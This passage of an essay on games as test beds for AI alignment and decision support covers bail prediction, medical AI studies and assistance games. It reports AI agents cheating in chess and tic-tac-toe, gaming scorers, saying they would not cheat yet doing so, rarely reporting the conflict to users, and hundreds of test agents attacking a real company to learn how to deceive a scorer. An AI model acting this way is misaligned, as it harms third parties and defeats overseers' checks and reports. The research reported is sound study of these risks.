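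Neither sentence specifies whether the agent may use an engine for help. The new one removes an impossible demand and makes the test sound more like an ordinary game, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The experiment does show that a result from one set of instructions may not hold for another. Rewording the instructions could not change how likely a confined chess program is to make illegal moves.

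Palisade Research has since written that behavioural research of this kind mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions. Its chess study is a good existence proof, because some agents acted outside the game to win, although nobody had suggested this. But the study can't show how often agents do this in ordinary use, or whether they would break a clearly stated rule.

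### When honest play costs more

Ambiguity matters less if the agent has an honest way to succeed. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) adapted Palisade's test for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, using chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe. In tic-tac-toe, the agent earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It could buy a hint that gave the best next move, and the researchers varied the hint's price.

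If a hint deducts *c* points, an agent that wins with one hint scores 10 − *c*. It scores 7 when the deduction is 3, and −1 when the deduction is 11, the same as for a loss. As the deduction rose, all three models chose cheating over hints more often, and at 11 they almost never took a hint. In both games, Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least.

The agents seem to have weighed the downsides of each option against its benefits, but points can't have been their only consideration. Cheating didn't lower the score, so an agent that cared only about its score would never have given up points for a hint. Kroiz and colleagues don't know what else influenced the agents, though they suggest that the models may have some bias against cheating. Their project lasted two weeks and used only 20 runs for each hint penalty, so the findings are preliminary.

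Agents also played a practice game before the real one. In tic-tac-toe, both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more in the real game after losing the practice game than after winning it. Merely telling o3 that it had lost made no significant difference, and telling GPT-5 had a weaker effect than a real loss. Testing an agent by describing a difficult situation may therefore give a different result from putting the agent in that situation.

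Agents behave in similar ways outside games. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. In one, an agent records sales on the last day of the quarter and can't reach its quota without logging an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. Every leading model they tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. Giving models a way to abandon the task, or telling them not to exploit particular features of it, substantially reduced this behaviour but didn't end it, which suggests that ambiguous instructions are only part of the cause.

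Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model in each pair exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. They suggest the difference may arise because much of the training used coding tasks. Reinforcement learning also made AlphaZero strong, but AlphaZero never played an illegal move, so its training could never reward one. The same method can reward tampering when an agent has a wider choice of actions and tampering raises the score.

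How often agents cheat varies too much between tasks for a single figure to describe it. *Every Model Cheats* cites findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites another METR report, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of one test.

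Asking a model how it would behave is not a reliable substitute for testing it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of 120 trials with impossible coding tasks. Across five models at three levels of pressure, what the models said was only weakly related to what they did, and the relationship could have been due to chance. In three of the models, only 27% of the trials with cheating ended in a report that clearly explained to the user the conflict between the task and its test.

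Many of these tests give the agent a goal that it can't reach by permitted means. A chess program in a hopeless position can still play by the rules, because it has a legal move until the game ends and losing is a normal result. A general agent may need an equally clear way to fail. For example, an office manager who asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant could tell it to report back if none is available.

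### The July 2026 attack

Palisade's researchers had deliberately left it possible for their agents to interfere. OpenAI intended to keep the agents in its July test isolated from one another, but its precautions failed.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

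The agents had already worked out the answers that the test required. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the main aim of the attack, which targeted a real company, was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and they were looking for a way to deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

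Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. Critics of the chess study could argue that a model had mistaken the task for a puzzle, but that explanation doesn't work here. At least one agent refused to take part and described the activity as malicious. A clearer statement of the task's limits might have persuaded more of them to refuse, but agents that recognise a limit and cross it anyway need some other restraint.

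The investigation has important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data omitted some relevant activity. The agents under investigation were also unusual, since OpenAI had assigned them hacking tasks and one of the models was an internal one that OpenAI called highly persistent. The incident therefore can't show how often an ordinary office assistant would act similarly.

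It does show how a test can depend on a closed world that its designers have not fully built. No sequence of chess moves takes a bishop off the board and into another company's computers. OpenAI's test had a boundary only to the extent that its engineers had found and closed every route across it, and the number of agents made any mistake more likely to matter. Suppose each agent independently has a chance *p* of finding a gap. The chance that at least one of *N* agents finds it is

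1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *p* is one in 10,000 and *N* is 20,000, the chance is about 86%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a boundary that almost always holds for one agent may fail for a large group. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way past the boundary can tell the rest.

*Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark in which stronger protections reduced exploits by 87.7%. Agents that cheated on 10% of tasks before such a change would still cheat on about 1.2% afterwards. A bank might accept that rate when agents draft letters, but not when they make payments.

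### Concepts that the rules supply

The rules of chess also define the concepts used to state its goal. Whether a king is in checkmate depends only on the position, and the program has a complete description of that position. The program can't get the concept of a king wrong, because within the game a king is only a symbol that moves in certain ways. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) distinguishes this reduced world of chess engines from the sport people play.

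A program confined to legal moves has a winning position exactly when the stored game shows one. In Palisade's test the two could differ, because an agent with access to the files can make the stored game show a winning position that no legal play produced. Someone then has to decide whether that counts as winning, because the rules of chess don't cover it.

A general model may need a clearer goal even in an ordinary game. *Game Arena* (2026), which compares language models in several games, tells them to play their strongest move. Its designers explain that without this instruction, a model might reasonably think the user wanted a friendly or entertaining game.

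Goals about the physical world are harder to state than goals in a board game. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) tests models on chess and warns that its method needs a reliable account of what each action does and a state description that captures every relevant difference. Less formal settings may lack both.

Alignment researchers often use the example of a machine told to make as many diamonds as possible. Its designers might define a diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. But a machine that learns about the world from data may represent the world without anything that corresponds neatly to an atom, and may change that representation as it learns more. Someone has to identify what counts as a diamond in each representation. If they get it wrong, the machine will pursue something else, even though the instruction to make diamonds was exactly what its designers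 meant.

Some researchers hope to avoid this by building machines whose goals, like those of chess programs, concern only a world their designers have described. Others doubt that describing such a world is any easier than describing the goal. Chess programmers can describe theirs because it is imaginary and contains only what the rules mention.

Another suggestion is to let the machine form its own concepts and then use labelled examples to find the ones people care about. The chess evidence is mixed. Lomasov and colleagues' probes detected familiar concepts less reliably in a strong network's later layers, even though experts had labelled the examples. A concept such as "harm to the patient" would be harder to label, and an error could have far worse consequences than one in chess.

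### Which chess findings depend on confinement

Maia's success at predicting moves is a finding about people, so it doesn't depend on keeping a powerful agent confined. But its data comes from a confined setting, because Lichess refuses illegal moves. The records therefore can't show which players would make an illegal move if they could. Some players do break other rules, as Carlson found when removing accounts that Lichess had flagged. A model of office workers trained only on the actions their software allowed would have the same gap, which would matter if the model later guided an agent with wider access.

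Human regularisation is less secure without a filter. Its penalty rules out an action only if the model of human behaviour gives that action zero probability. Language models give almost every possible answer some probability, so the penalty only discourages harmful actions. The penalty could still be useful in Palisade's test, since most chess players don't edit the game's files, but developers would need records of people who could have edited them and chose not to.

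The results on skill-compatible partners depend more than they seem to on the agents being confined by the rules. Hamade and colleagues' strong chess agents planned around a weak partner because the rules, which they couldn't override, gave that partner a share of the decisions. If an accounting firm paired a capable software agent with a trainee and rewarded the pair for accurate accounts, the agent might help her, or it might quietly redo her work, which would probably earn a higher reward. The chess agents couldn't redo their partner's moves. A firm that wanted the trainee to do part of the work would have to prevent the agent from taking over, or reward it for something other than the accounts.

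The Go experiments apply better to advanced AI, mainly as a warning. New attackers kept beating the versions of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested, even though the attackers could make only legal moves. Engineers who close one gap in a test environment face a similar problem, with a much larger set of possible actions.

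## Field studies of decisions with real consequences

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg hoped that their research would suggest a road map for other fields. They named medicine, law, hiring and lending, which have much higher stakes than chess, where a player who blunders loses some rating points. Higher stakes can change a decision in at least four ways.

Mistakes may harm people other than the one who makes them. If a judge jails a defendant without good reason, the defendant loses his freedom and perhaps his job. Some mistakes are permanent. A court can release the defendant later, but a doctor who overlooks a tumour can't give the patient back the time when it was treatable. People may also decide differently when their mistakes could hurt them too, as a judge might if she expects newspapers to blame her for a crime committed by someone she released. And people who work with a machine for months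 may lose or gain skill. If the machine then fails, that change matters more in a hospital than in a chess club.

### Bail decisions in New York

Jon Kleinberg, one of Maia's creators, had earlier studied judges. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must base this decision on what the defendant would probably do if released, and in New York may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. A bail decision is more like a game than most legal decisions, because the law fixes the goal and a released defendant either comes to court or doesn't. Sentencing also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a program that predicted reoffending better than judges would not necessarily choose better sentences.

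In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether a program could make these predictions better than judges. Their 2017 working paper describes the data, which cover 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The program combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. It learned to estimate a defendant's risk of missing court from age, current charge and criminal record. The researchers then tested it on defendants it had not seen.

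Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants. The paper estimates that by following the program's ranking, judges could have released the same number of people with up to 24.7% fewer missing court, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The paper calls the 24.7% reduction a reduction in "crime", which in the New York results means failing to appear.

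Judges may also have aims that the program ignores, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that following the ranking could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. They found smaller gains in data on 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large urban counties.

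### Outcomes that nobody sees

In a chess position with thirty legal moves, an engine can evaluate all thirty, including the 29 the player rejected. Court records cover only what followed the judge's actual decision, so if she jails a man before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court if released.

This makes the gains hard to estimate, because judges see things the records leave out. Suppose 10% of released defendants with a certain record miss court. The judge may have jailed others with the same record because they told her they were leaving the state. A program that learned only from the released defendants would predict the same 10% rate for the jailed ones.

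The problem arises only when the judge jailed a defendant whom the program would have released. When she released someone the program would have jailed, the records show what he did. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used differences between judges to make a comparison that needed only this second kind of disagreement. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

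Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient one releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. Now suppose the program jails the 100 defendants it considers riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. If 45 of those 100 were among the defendants who missed court, the remaining 800 include only 90 who did. The program would then jail as many people as the strict judge, but 22 fewer defendants would miss court. The lenient judge's records contain every outcome needed to calculate the program's result.

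Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges, and 18.7% fewer defendants missed court. Jailing additional defendants in order of predicted risk, highest first, would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction with an increase of 13 points.

These figures are more secure than the estimates of 24.7% and 41.9%, which also require releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume outcomes for those people based on similar defendants who went free. They report broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see and the program couldn't.

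Lending and hiring records have the same gap. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have, and a firm never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. Employers also want several things at once, so a program that predicts one of them well may still choose worse employees.

### When the judge bears part of the cost

A judge's mistake is visible if she releases a man who then commits a violent crime, but not if she jails a man who would have come to court. A judge who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to jail too many people, even if she predicts their behaviour perfectly.

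Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright argues that the results are consistent with judges using the recommendations to protect their reputations, because a visible mistake is less damaging if the algorithm recommended the same decision.

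If that is right, the recommendation changed what the judges had to lose as well as what they knew. A model trained to predict their decisions from older records would become less accurate once the recommendations were introduced, even if the defendants and the law stayed the same. A system built to infer the judges' goals might also mistake their fear of publicity for a strong aversion to missed court dates. This problem is smaller for Maia because Lichess rewards and penalises players by the same rating rules in every game.

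Judges can also reject a recommendation, for good or bad reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops methods for measuring, when some outcomes are missing, whether these overrides make decisions more accurate. The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated assume that the program's ranking decides every case, so the results could differ if judges saw the ranking but still made the decisions themselves.

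### Doctors who got used to AI help

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared the doctors' results without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

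| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a trial that compared only the last two rows of the table, AI would appear to improve detection by 2.9 points, although doctors using it found adenomas no more often than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI in this way.

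In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. The most obvious alternative explanation is workload. After Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more if they hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably a more important measure, did not change.

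Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a machine become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and also suspected over-reliance. A hospital might correct a lapse of attention within a day, but it would have to retrain doctors who had lost a skill.

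A longer study had the opposite result. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had started with high detection rates got better even when working without AI, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the finding but notes that the study covers only one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

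The detection rate may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. The doctors did not choose patients at random, so unrecorded differences between the two groups might explain some of the gap. Still, the detection rate was a good proxy for careful work when doctors had to find every adenoma themselves, and it may become a worse one if a machine raises it by finding growths that rarely matter.

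### A screening trial with better results

AI help improves some medical decisions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every examination in the group without AI. In the other group, a program selected which examinations needed two readers and helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

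Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave radiologists less to read. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detections didn't come from raising more false alarms.

To calculate these percentages, the researchers needed to count the cancers that screening had missed. Missed cancers aren't recorded on the day of screening, so they counted cancers that appeared before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial increase.

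### Copying mistakes and warning about them

A practice opponent should make human mistakes, because a player rated 1300 who trains against the chess engine Maia can learn to recognise and exploit the errors that her real opponents will make. But a clinical adviser that copied clinicians' mistakes would pass them on to patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 170 feverish patients at clinics in Kenya whose clinicians had no AI help. Of these patients, 135 received antibiotics, but only 79 received the right treatment, which for some meant no antibiotic. A model trained to match these clinicians would recommend antibiotics for most feverish patients. It could predict the clinicians' decisions very well and still often recommend the wrong treatment.

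However, imitation doesn't preserve every mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, then simulated releasing defendants, starting with those it predicted judges were most likely to release. This model of the judges did much better than the judges. The researchers infer that when judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's appearance, they were mostly responding to noise. A model of typical decisions averages out one-off errors but keeps the ones that most people make. It may also average out skill, which could be one reason the strongest Maia model plays worse than the people it learned from.

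An adviser can use a model of mistakes without repeating them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggested that a program that knows when people are likely to go wrong would be a valuable guide, and their blunder predictor was a step towards one. Whether such a program should warn someone depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a clinician is about to make a mistake, *h* the chance that a warning would prevent it, *L* the harm it would do, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. A warning is worthwhile if

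*p* · *h* · *L* > *c*.

If *p* is 2% and *h* is one half, the harm *L* must be more than 100 times as bad as the interruption. A missed heart defect is easily that harmful, but an unnecessary bottle of cough syrup may not be. A chess engine can estimate *L* as the drop in the chance of winning, but in a clinic someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

The Kenyan study was a randomised trial of AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes clinical officers type during a visit. If the notes suggest a serious error, the tool shows a red alert. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor to consult. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have sent the child home without the tool. Instead she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed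 a heart defect.

The trial included 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when officers had the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at clinics run by the same company, had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But in the trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were consistent with no effect.

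Better decisions may have had little effect on these outcomes because treatment rarely fails in primary care, with or without AI. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. Hamade and colleagues could count wins to show that their chess agents helped a weak partner, because a slightly better decision often changes the result of a game between equally strong teams.

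Officers also often didn't fully follow the tool's advice, even when it was sound. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in just 28.4%. Some officers may have lacked the time to follow the advice, or the medicines or tests that the tool recommended.

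AI Consult checks for errors in what the officer has already written. A tool more like the chess blunder predictor would estimate the risk of error from the case, and perhaps from the officer's experience and the time of day. It could then prompt her to slow down before she decides. Building one would require a very large number of decisions labelled right or wrong. Stockfish had labelled many millions of moves for the chess predictor, whereas experts in the Kenyan trial reviewed 2,000 visits.

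### Adding stakes to chess

Chess players care about their ratings, and the best also compete for prizes and have reputations to protect. Researchers can raise the stakes further by paying players to win, which could show effects of stakes that field studies can't easily show. The bail and medical studies didn't vary the stakes while keeping the decision the same, but an experimenter could give players the same positions with no prize and with $100 for winning, then see whether they blunder less for the money and whether Maia still predicts their moves.

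Payments could also imitate a judge's mixed incentives if players earned money for winning but paid a fine for any blunder that spectators noticed. Players who then chose safe moves that win less often would be behaving like a judge who jails people to protect her reputation. The experimenter could introduce a third party by letting the result determine how much a stranger receives.

Changes in skill may be the easiest effect to study in chess. Researchers could randomly choose half the members of a chess club to practise with an engine's hints for three months, then compare everyone's play without hints. This would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study, because any change in how busy the players were would affect both groups. It would still provide little evidence about whether doctors lose skill, since finding a tactic and noticing an adenoma are different abilities.

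Researchers could also use chess to test methods for dealing with missing outcomes. They could hide the engine's evaluations of all the moves that players rejected, estimate them from the remaining data, and compare the estimates with the hidden values. Kleinberg and colleagues can't run this check on defendants whom judges jailed.

No ethical experiment could reproduce the harm these decisions can cause. A stranger who receives $20 less because a player lost her queen is harmed far less than someone who spends two months in jail. The player has also agreed to take part and knows the most she can lose. If a large enough payment changed her moves, that would show that she responds to money, which may be a poor guide to how a doctor decides when a patient could die.

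## The case for and against further research on games

Computer scientists have defended research on chess by comparing the game to the fruit fly since the 1960s, when the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called it the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists have learned a great deal about human heredity from fruit flies, even though flies are not much like people. Critics have also drawn their best objections from this comparison.

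### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, did much to spread Kronrod's phrase. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), he imagined someone in 1910 asking the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan why he didn't study elephants, which are far more useful. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks, cost little to feed and fit in a bottle by the thousand.

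McCarthy already thought that computer chess had failed in this role. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), he blamed sport and commerce, which gave programmers reasons to keep their improvements secret and to plan only as far as the next tournament. In 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, McCarthy's *AI as Sport* compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, with some science but mainly very fast flies as the result.

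Human players ignore most moves, reuse a judgement from one position in a similar one, and divide the board into parts that they analyse separately. Some early programs also skipped unpromising moves or reused judgements, but later programmers dropped both techniques because examining every move on a faster computer won more games. McCarthy, who saw this as a loss, suggested imagining a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well on it as on a normal board, but programs of that time could not have searched deeply because they couldn't divide the position.

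*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces how most chess programs came to use minimax, a method that assumes White will always choose the branch with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest. Minimax was easy to write and hard to break, and it played better on every new computer. Chess programmers could therefore show steady progress when most of AI could not, and by the 1970s they had almost abandoned the alternatives. Ensmenger concludes that chess was "probably not the drosophila of AI" if the test is whether it produced fundamental theory.

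Research on fruit flies also had drawbacks. Its success made some kinds of genetics dominant while embryology was neglected. Interest in the flies faded once mapping their chromosomes became routine, then revived when geneticists brought new wild flies into the laboratory to study populations. Ensmenger writes that computer chess had no such revival.

That verdict dates from before AlphaZero and Maia. Kasparov later argued, in an editorial on AlphaZero, that chess was still a "laboratory of cognition" despite the dominance of machines. Maia might count as the second act, since it replaced games between engines with games between ordinary people, which is something like bringing wild flies into fruit fly research.

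McCarthy's complaint could still apply to the new research. Move-matching accuracy is another single number to compete over, and a team could raise it with a larger network without learning anything about why people make mistakes. Carlson's comparison of two copies of one program, one with engine scores and one without, is closer to what McCarthy wanted, because it tested a cause.

### What cheap experiments are good for

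Other groups can check chess results quickly, as they did with the 2020 finding that search makes predictions worse, but nobody can rerun the Polish colonoscopy study with the same doctors, because they have already used the AI tool.

The agreed goal is an equally good reason to use chess, because it lets researchers study errors separately from aims. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out when nobody knows the goal. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg mention a related advantage, that a model system lets researchers state a task very cleanly, as in move-matching.

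Games also let researchers safely look for failures in superhuman systems. When Tseng and colleagues tried to make a Go program fail, the worst result was a lost game, whereas OpenAI's July test ended in an attack on a real company. But the Go program could make only legal moves, so these experiments can't show how to safely test a system that lacks that limit.

One reader of *Deception Chess* thought the game had little bearing on whether people can get alignment research from AI systems they distrust, but praised it as quick and competent work. The reader wanted many people to collect many pieces of weak evidence on important questions. That approach is reasonable if everyone remembers that the evidence is weak. The organiser was less sure that the project deserved praise.

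### False confidence and lost effort

Miller and colleagues warned that beating a chess oracle might make developers overconfident. But they thought failure would be informative, because if people can't use untrustworthy advice even in chess, they are less likely to manage it with a more powerful system.

A safety method's failure in a board game can be much more informative than its success. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 30% chance of working on advanced AI. She thinks a method that would work on advanced AI has a 95% chance of working in chess, and one that wouldn't has a 60% chance, because chess is easier. By Bayes' rule, success in chess should raise her estimate from 30% to about 40%, while failure should lower it to about 5%. A developer who became 90% confident after seeing the success would be making the mistake that Miller and colleagues feared.

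This reasoning holds only if chess is the easier setting in the respect that matters. Max, the beginner with deceptive advisers, had trouble with chess notation, but that is weak evidence about people who take advice in their own profession.

Critics can also argue that work on games takes effort away from more realistic tests. Ensmenger's history supports this worry, since minimax displaced methods that might have taught researchers more. The risk is probably smaller now. Human-compatible chess is a minor branch of alignment research and uses free game records, so ending it would release few people and little money for other work. The objection is stronger when researchers can test a behavior directly. To learn whether agents tamper with files, for example, researchers can give them ordinary office tasks, and chess would add little beyond a familiar example.

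### Helping a builder whose plan is hidden

Some researchers have kept the convenience of a game but hidden its goal from the machine. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant earn the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one in a simplified version of Minecraft (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). The person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are over 10<sup>400</sup> possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies.

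Each correct change to a block earns the pair one point, and each wrong change costs one. If the assistant believes with probability *p* that a certain block belongs in a certain place, then adding it is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is positive only if *p* is above one half. Otherwise the assistant does better to wait and learn from what the person builds next. The program extends AlphaZero's network to also predict the blueprint and the person's actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead.

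To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several ways of modelling how people build. After ten minutes alone, people had finished 80% of a house on average. Models that only maximised points had finished at least 99%, and they predicted people's actions badly. The best imitation model predicted people's actions well but had finished only 41%. Laidlaw and colleagues then added search to it, using the method that Jacob and colleagues had developed for chess, Go and Diplomacy. With search, the model finished 75% of the house and its predictions were only slightly worse.

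Pure imitation was therefore weak outside board games too, and much the same remedy worked, with 18 sessions instead of millions of games. Jacob and colleagues suggested that imitation falls short because it fails to capture planning, while Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate. Where else the remedy should work depends on which explanation is right.

The assistant cut the number of blocks its simulated builder had to place or break from 245 to 179, and the pair completed slightly more of the house. In a study, 16 people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player.

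Hiding the goal removes only part of what makes a game easy. The researchers gave participants blueprints to build from, so no one changed her mind or disagreed with anyone else about what to build. The assistant also learned from a fixed model of how people build, the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. If the model is wrong about a person, the assistant may misread her plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language models that talk with a user. Its tests deliberately give the assistant an inaccurate model of the simulated user.

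The shared reward matters too. Laidlaw and colleagues tried training a different assistant that earned points only from its own blocks, and warned that such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

### Language models with planted faults

Other researchers train a fault into a language model so that they know what a good test should find. They call the result a model organism, another term from biology. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can check whether an investigator has found it, even though the conversations are open-ended.

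Such faults can spread well beyond the training material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with faults from training in medicine, finance and sport. The models answered each of 168 prompts from outside the training field eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

Figures like these need to be compared with rates after harmless training. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that this research needs stronger evidence, trained models on harmless preferences, including preferences about beauty. Another model classified 5.88% of the coherent answers as misaligned in one case and 4.52% in another. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code, so a rate near 5% is poor evidence that the training data contained anything harmful. The rates near 30% are much higher, though they come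 from a different test.

A planted fault may also differ from one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that faults taught through invented documents were easier to detect than faults taught through examples of the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a study in which findings about the inner workings of models with planted faults depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained them. An auditor with a good record on planted faults could therefore miss an accidental one. Chess has an advantage here, because the mistakes in its records are ones that people really made.

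The table compares the three test systems on the five properties of games.

| Property | Chess | Minecraft building | Language models with planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and uncontested goal | Yes, and programs know it | Yes, but the assistant doesn't know it | Only the planted fault is certain |
| Complete rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easy checking | Exact for results, estimated for most moves | Exact for every block | Exact for naming the fault, a matter of judgement for most answers |
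| Closed world | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low stakes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the model stays in the laboratory |

None of the three has high stakes, and none has people who disagree about what they want.

### Predicting choices outside games

Researchers have also built models that predict human choices outside chess. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on over 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models did in nearly all of the experiments. Because Centaur covers gambling, memory and learning tasks, it could help researchers learn which of Maia's lessons apply only to chess.

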